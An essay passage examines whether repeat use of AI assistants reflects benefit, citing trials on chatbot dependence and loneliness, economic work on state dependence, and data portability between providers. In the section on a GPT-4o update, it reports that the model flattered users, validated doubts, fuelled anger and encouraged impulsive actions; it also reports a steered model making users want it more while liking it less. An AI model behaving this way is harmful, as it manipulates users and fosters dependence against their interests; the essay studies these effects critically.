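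Relief from distress is a harder case for the defence, because even a reflective person might choose it. Owen is frightened, asking calms him for ten minutes, and he may be right then that asking will feel better than not asking. The expected gain from that visit is positive. But he may have learned from earlier visits to find an unanswered worry unbearable, in which case those visits have made his outside option, not asking, worse. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out this effect, as they acknowledge when they distinguish moreishness from addiction. In formal theories of addiction, past use changes how a person feels both with the substance and without it.

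### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction separate wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. According to the theory of incentive sensitisation, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system overreact to the drug and to reminders of it, so the urge to use the drug can grow while the pleasure stays the same. If the same can happen with an AI, return visits would reflect wanting and might continue long after liking had faded.

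Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this in a randomised trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the trial and recruited 2,028 adults who matched the British population in age, gender and race. Each participant talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in the spring and early summer of 2025.

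The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that was already well behind the best systems. The researchers changed how it wrote with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it produces text. Adding the vector made the model write as if it wanted a relationship, with jokes, displays of emotion, confidences and claims to have lived through things. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, ranging from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

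After each conversation, people rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings for the relationship-seeking versions fell about as fast as ratings for the others rose. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions at any stage, so the friendlier manner made the AI more appealing but not more useful.

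Kirk and colleagues used separation distress to measure wanting. Each Friday, people rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Distress averaged about 6 points higher among people using the relationship-seeking versions. It rose for everyone, by about 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI altogether. People who had used a relationship-seeking version also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

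The researchers then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 45.2% | aligned engagement |
| down | down | 18.1% | aligned disengagement |
| up | down | 13.8% | healthy satiation |
| down | up | 23.0% | signals of dependency formation |

Almost a quarter of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. A relationship-seeking AI made this pattern more common. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed the pattern (a "number needed to harm" of 23), a difference of about 4 percentage points. The number needed to harm was also 23 for personal conversations compared with political ones. It was 11, or about 9 points, for people who had both a relationship-seeking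 AI and personal conversations compared with people who had neither. The statistical evidence is considerably stronger for this last comparison than for the other two.

"Harm" here means showing the pattern, which is loosely defined. It depends on whether each trend went up or down, however slightly, and the wanting trend rests on at most four weekly answers. Someone whose interest dipped a little and who felt slight distress in the final week would count as showing signs of dependency. Distress rose across the whole trial near the end, so some of the 23.0 per cent may be such people. The comparison between versions is more reliable than that percentage because everyone faced the same ending.

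The month of use had no measurable benefit for people's wellbeing. The researchers used standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI made no difference to emotional health, and the estimate rules out an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. They had no clear effect on social health either. People felt better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking AI, but that benefit shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group who had used the AI only once suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than did harm, but people weren't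 randomly assigned to use the AI once or for a month.

A count of visits could not have shown any of this, because the researchers scheduled the sessions and paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. Of those who started, 91 per cent completed the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions. Someone losing interest in every respect and someone growing attached to something they enjoyed less would both have logged about twenty weekday sessions.

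That also limits what the trial can show about return visits in ordinary life. Nobody could come more often, or stop without losing money, so we don't know whether the 23.0 per cent would have visited more or less often than the others if everyone had been free to choose. The trial does establish that the same attendance can go with very different changes in wanting and liking.

The nearest thing to a voluntary return came at the end of the study, when participants learned that the researchers were about to shut down the servers. They could leave at once or spend more of their own time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left, so the choice was a fairly good indicator of attachment. But about as many people said goodbye to the relationship-avoiding versions as to the relationship-seeking ones, partly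 because surprisingly many said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16 per cent of those people felt more negative about it afterwards, so even this freely chosen visit had more than one meaning.

The measure of wanting is also limited because it relies on people's responses to one statement, while wanting in the theory includes urges that people aren't aware of. This is why Wadsley and Ihssen used reaction times. Sadness at an ending is also different from an urge to begin again, and people are often sad when things that were good for them end. Kirk and colleagues reply that in a healthy relationship the early excitement fades while the attachment deepens and brings benefits. In their trial, people's sense that the AI understood them declined by about 1.7 points a week as distress rose. This makes the worrying interpretation more plausible, though it too is based on self-reports.

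### The ChatGPT update that did well on daily returns

OpenAI's own experience had already shown how much return rates can mislead. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that the company had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and that by April 2025 the share who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

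That month, OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It ran A/B tests on the candidates that scored best for intelligence and safety, giving different versions to different groups of users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. OpenAI still released it on Friday 25 April.

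OpenAI decided to withdraw an update to GPT-4o after users immediately complained about its absurd flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that A/B tests had seemed to show that users liked the model, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the testers' judgment. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

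The evidence about return rates comes from employees, most of whom the reporters don't name, and the article doesn't give the size of the increase. Returns were only one of the signals in HH's favour, and the OpenAI users who complained loudest may not be typical. Still, the employees and the company agree on the main point, that tests of user behaviour favoured a version that worried people who examined its conversations.

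Agarwal and colleagues could reasonably reply that HH is not evidence against their claim, which is about lasting returns, because a brief test mostly captures the period when tempting content also brings people back. The trial by Kirk and colleagues partly supports this reply. The steering vector that made their model seek a relationship also made it more sycophantic, and the model's extra appeal was greatest in the first session and shrank by more than half within a month. A longer test of HH might have shown the same decline. But it would have had to track people's visits after their enjoyment began to fade, and the trial suggests that some people would by then have wanted the AI more.

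OpenAI remained interested in daily returns after the episode. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as the default model, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The accompanying memo's goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

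## Do lonely people use chatbots more, or does heavy use make people lonelier?

In several studies, people who use chatbots heavily are lonelier than people who use them lightly. Teresa's case suggests one reason: lonely people look for company. But heavy use could also make people lonely by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Or something else could cause both. A breakup, for example, might leave a person lonely and also awake at two in the morning, asking a chatbot questions they don't want to ask anyone they know.

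A chatbot may also relieve loneliness, with the person returning often because the relief wears off. Suppose Teresa's loneliness on a ten-point scale would be 8 without the chatbot and is 6 with it, while a neighbour who never uses one is at 3. Comparing the two would show that Teresa is twice as lonely, even though the chatbot has helped her.

These accounts predict different things over time:

| Account | What changes first | If the person stops using the chatbot |
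|---|---|---|
| Loneliness causes use | loneliness | loneliness stays the same |
| Use causes loneliness | use | loneliness falls |
| An event causes both | the event | loneliness stays the same |
| Loneliness causes use, and use relieves it | loneliness, which dips after each session | loneliness rises |

If someone's chatbot use rises before their loneliness does, that doesn't prove the use caused it. After a breakup, someone might start talking to a chatbot that night but feel loneliest two months later, when friends have stopped checking on them. Their use would predict their loneliness without causing it. A better test is for researchers to tell people to stop using the chatbot and measure whether they become less lonely. The researchers have to make that decision because someone who stops after making a friend will be less lonely because of the friend. An analyst with only a usage log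 can't test the order of changes or the effect of stopping, because the log doesn't measure loneliness.

### A trial that left the amount of use to the participants

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab worked with OpenAI on the best-known trial, published in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The researchers gave people a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The 981 people who finished exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

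The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four. Most participants used it for little more than the required 140 minutes, while a small group used it for far longer. The heaviest users socialised less by the end of the study than at the start, and their dependence and problematic use had risen.

Only the first of these results comes from a randomised comparison. Researchers assigned the engaging voice at random, so the people who got it were otherwise much like those who didn't. They didn't assign anyone to longer daily use. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, she might have talked to the chatbot more and seen her friends less, and she would have finished the study lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't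 fix this, because the breakup came later. OpenAI and MIT's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) therefore treats the link between longer daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation.

Phang and colleagues reported some differences between conditions, such as less loneliness with voice than with text, but only after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment can undo the benefit of randomising. If an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, voice users and text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot may differ in other ways.

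Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but also socialised less. No group went without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether either change would have happened anyway. More than 60 per cent of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete the study.

Alongside the trial, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional content, and 4,076 users answered a survey. It also followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT, for up to three months. Users counted as heavy if they were among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

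Even among these people, most conversations contained little emotion. A small minority accounted for much of it, and for a few of them it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than randomly chosen voice users to call ChatGPT a friend. (The survey appeared on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so it probably missed many of the people it was about.)

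Over time, emotional content mostly stayed level or declined, but it increased for a small group of users. Phang and colleagues write that they couldn't investigate whether the model's behaviour or something in those users' lives caused the increase. OpenAI had run classifiers on the conversations themselves, which gave it far more information than a usage log would, but it still didn't know enough about users' lives to tell these explanations apart.

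### Relief that may not last

Experiments on short periods of use have had more favourable results. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or romance. A single session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants had underestimated how much it would help. In a second experiment, the companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

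De Freitas and colleagues also compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. The relief depended more on whether people felt heard than on how well the chatbot handled the conversation. These findings support the explanation that Teresa comes back because the assistant helps her, at least for an evening or a week.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day they either chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Only the students who texted another person became less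 lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

The students were free to continue afterwards, so this trial also provides evidence about voluntary returns. Those with a human partner were the most likely to continue, which fits the idea that people return to what helps them. But the chatbot users were more likely to continue than the journal writers, although neither activity had affected loneliness. The chatbot users' better mood may explain this. If so, return visits would have been a reasonable guide to students' mood after a chat but a poor guide to their loneliness.

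Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a companion chatbot with word games and found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games had been more habit-forming. Only 183 people took part, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. The much larger month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no benefit to wellbeing.

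In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, argues that a starving person with nothing else to eat should eat potato chips, but that chips shouldn't replace better food. Teresa knows nobody, whereas first-year students are surrounded by their peers. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, so the student trials can't settle whether Teresa's evenings are doing her good.

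### Which comes first over a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) examined which changed first, loneliness or social use of chatbots. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent had recently used a chatbot socially, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions.

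People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Both of the first two accounts could therefore be right, with loneliness and use each increasing the other. But when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use, but not the reverse. Dunn's explanation is that connection is a more stable trait and so is harder for a chatbot to change. The result for isolation could also be a fluke, since it rests on a single survey question. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution.

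The study also found that people who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). No other major life event was followed by an increase in use. This counts against sudden events, such as breakups, as the main cause of both loneliness and heavy use. However, few people will have had a breakup in any given four months, and surveys that far apart could miss three weeks of heavy use. A slow cause, such as worsening depression, might not be counted as an event.

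Interviews suggest instead that loneliness can lead people to use chatbots. Researchers at Aalto University spoke to 18 active users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to them during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the team also found more signs of loneliness and depression in Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika than in posts by comparison groups. The interviews can't show how common such difficulties are among users in general, but they make it risky to blame the app for all the signs of distress in the posts. Someone who downloads Replika after a death will probably write sadder posts for a while with or without it.

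### Taking the assistant away

The most direct test so far came in November 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

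The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing people in person more often. Two weeks after the study ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered the follow-up survey. Giving up AI made no significant difference to people's emotional state or general wellbeing.

So use itself can apparently make people a little lonelier, even when they aren't looking for a companion. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84 per cent of the participants, and only about 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Small practical questions give people a reason to talk to each other, and an assistant that answers them removes that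 reason. Even Ruth might be slightly lonelier because she no longer rings another bookkeeper about tax rules.

The effect is small, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming. Participants knew which group they were in, and 42 per cent of the two-week group wrote that their social lives had changed little or not at all. About 14 per cent of that group and 26 per cent of the other group left before the end, and nearly one in five of those who finished the two weeks had used AI when they weren't supposed to. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and Owen might well have refused. So few participants used ChatGPT for company that the average is a poor guide to what would happen to Teresa if somebody took her chatbot away.

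People's estimates of how much time they spent with AI each day were unrelated to how much less lonely they became without it. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant becomes part of people's routines over the years. A company could look up an account's age in its records, but an old account isn't necessarily a sign of dependence. Ruth's account will be old too, because the assistant has been good at tax for a long time.

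### Similar use, different lives

Averages also hide differences between users that no single causal account would cover. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Longer sessions were weakly correlated with greater loneliness (r = 0.10), but frequency of use had no significant correlation with it.

They then used a clustering method, which groups people with similar answers, and arrived at seven profiles. Three of them are especially useful here. The last four columns give the distance from the survey average in standard deviations:

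| Profile | Share of users | Session length | Frequency | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | 0.68 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.75 |

The first two groups use their chatbots almost equally often, but they differ in loneliness by 1.3 standard deviations, and the lonelier group has shorter sessions. Looking for frequent visits or long sessions would identify the lonely users in these two groups no better than chance, and possibly worse.

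The fulfilled dependent users are harder to interpret. They have the longest sessions and the highest scores for problematic use, but they are less lonely than average, have adequate social lives and say the chatbot has improved their dealings with other people. Liu and colleagues compare them to devoted gamers who benefit from their hobby. It might also be that their habit hasn't harmed them yet, and a single survey can't distinguish these possibilities. Either way, loneliness and dependence can occur separately.

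The seven profiles overlap heavily. Their average score on a standard measure of how well groups separate was slightly below zero, which means that a typical respondent was about as close to a neighbouring profile as to their own. It is safer to treat the profiles as rough descriptions of overlapping groups than as seven distinct kinds of person.

Why people use a chatbot seems to matter more than how much. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. More intense use was associated with higher wellbeing, while using the service mainly for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing. Among people who came mainly for other reasons, each standard deviation increase in intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.30 higher. Among those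 who came mainly for companionship, the estimates imply almost no difference (about −0.01).

That study measured intensity with a seven-question scale, which only partly matches what a log would record. Only one question asks about time per day. Another asks whether people are proud to tell others that they use the service, which happy people may find easier to agree with. The researchers therefore also asked for real conversations, and 237 participants donated 4,664 chat sessions. In these data, intensity no longer had a clear relationship with wellbeing, but people with a larger share of companionship conversations still tended to have lower wellbeing.

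The donated chats also showed that people's stated reasons describe their use poorly. Only 11.8 per cent of those surveyed gave companionship as their main purpose, but 92.9 per cent of donors had at least one companionship conversation. However, people with lower wellbeing and people who confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate, according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences. They say their main result could arise because companionship use replaces human contact or because unhappy people seek it out.

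The same group surveyed Character.AI users again about a year later, and 439 of the 1,182 people responded (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Living with AI Companions*, 2026). Those who had used chatbots intensely at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later. People who kept up heavy social use had slightly lower wellbeing, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. This fits the result of taking ChatGPT away. But the second survey measured use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so the same pattern would appear if people had turned to chatbots because their friends moved away during the year.

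After a year, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had used it more heavily at the start were more likely to have stayed. Among people with similar levels of use, those who had come mainly for companionship were no more or less likely to have stayed than the others, so retention would not have identified them.

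## How can being locked in look like loyalty?

Karim, the translator with two years of files in his account, opens his assistant as often as Ruth opens hers, although he thinks a rival is better. Using an assistant may make it harder to leave, so a company may mistake continued use for satisfaction.

Economists met the same problem in studies of work. People who had a job last year are more likely to have one this year, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gives two possible reasons. In true state dependence, having the job changed the person's preferences, prices or constraints, so an otherwise identical person who hadn't had it would now behave differently. In spurious state dependence, people differed all along in ways that the data don't record, and last year's job only reflects those differences.

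The difference matters for policy because a temporary jobs programme can do lasting good if a spell of unemployment makes later unemployment more likely, but not if some people are simply more prone to unemployment.

### Same repeat rate, different causes

Heckman explains the problem with people drawing red and black balls from urns. Here is an invented version about weekly use of an assistant.

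In population A, tastes are fixed. Half the people have a 90 per cent chance of using the assistant in any week and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, regardless of what they did the week before. In population B, everyone is alike, but use leads to more use. Each person has an 82 per cent chance of using the assistant after a week of use and an 18 per cent chance after a week away.

In both populations, half the people use the assistant each week, and 82 per cent of one week's users return the next. (In A, nine in ten of a week's users are keen, so the return rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.) An analyst who only compares each week with the next can't tell A from B.

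A third week of data helps tell A from B. In A, the people who stayed away in the first week and came in the second are an even mixture of the two types, so 50 per cent of them return in the third week, compared with 82 per cent in B. Heckman credits earlier work on accidents with showing that this kind of separation needs each person's history over time. Usage logs contain such histories, so they might make it possible.

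There could also be a population C, whose members use the assistant in every week they have a suitable project and in no other week. A project has an 82 per cent chance of lasting into the next week, and someone without a project has an 18 per cent chance of getting one. Past use does not affect anyone's later use, yet every possible sequence of weeks is as likely in C as in B, so records of weekly use cannot distinguish the two populations.

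We could tell them apart if something brought people in for a reason unrelated to their tastes or projects. The last column below covers the case where a free offer brings everybody in for one week.

| Population | Why use persists | Return after a week of use | Return after a week away, then a week of use | Use in the week after the free offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fixed tastes | 82% | 50% | 50% |
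| B | past use | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| C | changing needs | 82% | 82% | 50% |

### What supermarket discounts can show

Supermarkets often make offers like this. Suppose a household usually buys one brand of orange juice but picks up another when it is on sale. If the household keeps buying the second brand after the price goes back up, more often than its earlier purchases would predict, the purchase itself has probably made that brand more attractive. This test requires prices to change fairly often, for reasons that have little to do with the household's tastes. With constant prices, households would rarely leave their usual brands, and an analyst couldn't tell whether they preferred those brands or bought them out of habit.

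Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi studied this kind of persistence in packaged groceries in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (2010). Shoppers were more likely to choose a product they had bought before. The effect remained after the researchers allowed flexibly for differences in taste, so these shoppers were not like population A. Temporary tastes that last several shopping trips, as in population C, did not explain it either.

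Dubé and colleagues then considered three reasons why buying a brand might lead a shopper to buy it again. The purchase might change the shopper's preferences, which the researchers call a form of loyalty. The shopper might want to avoid searching for alternatives. Or the shopper might have learned what one product is like and be unsure about the rest. The study's data fit loyalty but not search or learning.

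A household that is loyal in this sense likes the brand partly because it bought the brand, and a discount on another brand might have led it to like that one instead. The result is useful for thinking about assistants because a shopper has no files to lose by changing juice. If inertia keeps people buying the same juice anyway, a company can't rule out inertia among its users just by making its service easy to leave.

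Measuring the size of the effect is harder than detecting it, because shoppers bought things before the records began and an analyst has to make assumptions about those earlier purchases. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) tested the usual assumptions on simulations and real shopping records. They found that a poor assumption could put the estimate off by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. An AI company has an advantage because its log starts with each user's first session, but the log won't include any earlier use of a competitor's assistant.

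Heckman's study of married women's employment found that, among women past their childbearing years, having worked before made current work more likely, even after a very general allowance for unrecorded differences between the women. Methods that handled those differences badly greatly exaggerated the effect.

### True and spurious loyalty

Marketing researchers also use the word "spurious", but for almost the opposite case. In 1994 Alan Dick and Kunal Basu proposed that loyalty depends on how favourably a customer regards a brand compared with its competitors and how often they buy it again. A customer who prefers the brand and keeps buying it has true loyalty. One who keeps buying it without preferring it has spurious loyalty. One who prefers it but seldom buys it has latent loyalty, like an employee who likes Claude best but whose employer pays only for ChatGPT. The remaining customers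 have no loyalty.

Ruth's loyalty is true and Karim's is spurious. In Heckman's terms, however, Karim shows true state dependence, because his two years of use created the files that now keep him from leaving. Someone who had always preferred one assistant, and whose use of it changed nothing, would show true loyalty but spurious state dependence.

So even an analyst who had proved that past use causes future use would not know whether to worry, because it does so for Ruth, Owen and Karim alike. Ruth came to trust the assistant by checking its answers, while Owen's earlier questions about his heart may have made it harder for him to resist asking the next one.

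People can also move from one kind of loyalty to another. *The trajectory of customer loyalty* tests Dick and Basu's scheme on 6,109 households over six years. It criticises earlier tests for relying on a single point in time or on customers' memories, which can't reveal such movement. Suppose a competitor became better at tax than Ruth's assistant while her working papers accumulated in her old account. Her loyalty would turn from true to spurious while her visits stayed the same.

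### What people can take with them

Several things may keep a person with one assistant, but by late 2026 the main providers had made some of them much easier to transfer to another.

| What the person would lose | Could they take it to a competitor in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Stored memory (facts the assistant keeps about them) | Mostly, by copying text |
| Custom instructions | Yes |
| Chat history | Into Gemini, with restrictions; not directly between Claude and ChatGPT |
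| Work done in an employer's account | Often only with an administrator's help |
| Habits, such as knowing how to word a request | Partly |
| The manner of a particular model | No |

Google introduced tools for switching to Gemini from other AI assistants in March 2026. Sanglaji (2026) acknowledged in Google's *Make the switch* that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". To move memories, users copy a prompt from Gemini, give it to their old assistant and paste the answer back into Gemini. They can also upload their entire chat history and continue old conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the upload can take up to a day, and the tools exclude work and school accounts, anyone under 18, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google was still advertising the feature in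 November, in *ICYMI* (2026).

Anthropic uses the same copy-and-paste method for memories and says it takes under a minute. But Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes imports as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. That would suit Karim, whose preferred terms and formats would probably transfer. Teresa talks to her assistant about her late husband and her new town, so the import might drop what she most wants to keep. She could add those details by hand, but she would have to remember what she had told her old assistant.

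OpenAI lets people download their ChatGPT history as a ZIP file. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the link expires after 24 hours. A file is also not much use unless another service can read it. In September, 蘇 (2026) reported in the Chinese-language guide *換AI不用重教一次！* that memories, preferences and "skills" (reusable instructions for particular tasks) could move between Claude and ChatGPT in both directions, but complete conversations could not.

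Employees have fewer options. Ordinary members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can't export their own data and must ask the account's primary owner, as 蘇 notes. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says users can't export data from Business and Enterprise workspaces through ChatGPT's settings. An employee may keep returning to an assistant because the purchasing department chose it, and she may never have compared the alternatives.

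The industry doesn't agree that everything should be portable. Interoperable Context, a December 2026 letter that lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion as collaborators, says people should be able to move documents, instructions and skills from one AI tool to another. It makes an exception for conversation histories and memories, which it says users and platforms may reasonably expect to stay private. Privacy is a fair reason for caution, since a chat history can contain almost anything. But the exception covers much of what would make it hard for Teresa to switch tools, and less of what makes it hard for Karim.

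Users can't take a model's manner with them in an export file. Those who missed GPT-4o after OpenAI replaced it were attached to the model itself, since they still had their accounts. This kind of attachment can tie people more closely to a model than to the company that runs it.

This matters less to people who only ask one-off questions. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* points out that chatbots work fine without remembering anything. Someone who wants a recipe can switch assistants right away with almost no trouble.

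Good public data on switching are scarce. According to a post by YouMind, more than 2.5 million people pledged to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions in early 2026, after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of Defense, and removals of the app rose by 295 per cent in a day. Claude reached the top of the American chart of free apps on 1 March. These figures are weak evidence that many people felt able to leave, because people who pledge to cancel may not do it, and people who delete the app can still use the website. People can also use two assistants at once. Each company's log would then show a regular user, but not that the user already had an alternative.

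### Does emotional support from AI lead to more of it?

A person can also become stuck with AI in general, not just with one provider. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (June 2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. In their account, someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset and gets an unexpectedly kind answer. Next time, that person goes to the AI first, tells friends less and finds it harder to go back to them.

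The most direct evidence comes from the 28-day ChatGPT trial that Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would rather confide in, a person or an AI:

| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
| Free choice | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
| Impersonal | little change | little change |

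Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the change in some participants' stated preferences is better evidence of true state dependence than any log could supply. The free-choice group is especially relevant because it comes closest to normal use. The group that stuck to impersonal subjects hardly changed, so using an assistant for tasks doesn't seem to be enough unless the conversation turns personal at some point.

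Shi and colleagues concede that stated preferences may not match behaviour. In the same trial, the assigned conditions made no significant difference to how much time people spent with others, so the change in preference had not detectably changed their social lives within four weeks. Such an effect might take longer to appear, or might never occur.

Separate evidence suggests that people often start using AI for emotional support without planning to. About a quarter of users in an American survey had turned to AI for such support, and roughly 3 per cent of conversations on general-purpose assistants involve it. An analysis of Reddit posts suggests that many people with AI companions hadn't set out to find one. None of this evidence shows what happens to these users' friendships afterwards.

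Other steps in the argument are plausible but unmeasured. Shi and colleagues argue that the AI's constant availability makes human support seem harder to seek, and that companies add to this effect by designing for return visits and storing personal details. The trial didn't vary availability, memory or business models. It also can't distinguish path dependence from ordinary learning. People who find that an AI listens better than they expected have a reason to use it more, just as Ruth did after checking her answers. Path dependence in the stronger sense would require that people who happened to confide in a friend first end up with different habits from people who happened to try the AI first, even once both groups knew what confiding in a friend and in the AI was like.

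### When a cost of leaving is also a benefit

Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much an assistant remembers from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next. One objection is that people like being remembered. Sanglaji writes that the most helpful assistant is one that knows your preferences and past conversations, and Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* is aimed at people who have spent "months teaching another AI how you work". Those months of teaching were useful. Heckman makes a similar point about work, where experience may keep people employed because it has made them better at their jobs.

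A user can benefit from returning to an assistant and still be locked in to it. Suppose a novelist's assistant would be worth 3 to her if it knew nothing about her book, and its knowledge of her characters adds 2, for a total of 5. A better competitor would be worth 4 without that knowledge, so she is right to stay, and her return visits reflect a real benefit. But if she could take the knowledge with her, the competitor would be worth 6. Because she can't, the knowledge that makes her assistant more useful also keeps her from a better one. Her visits may seem to reflect only the value of the company's product, but part of that value comes from her own work.

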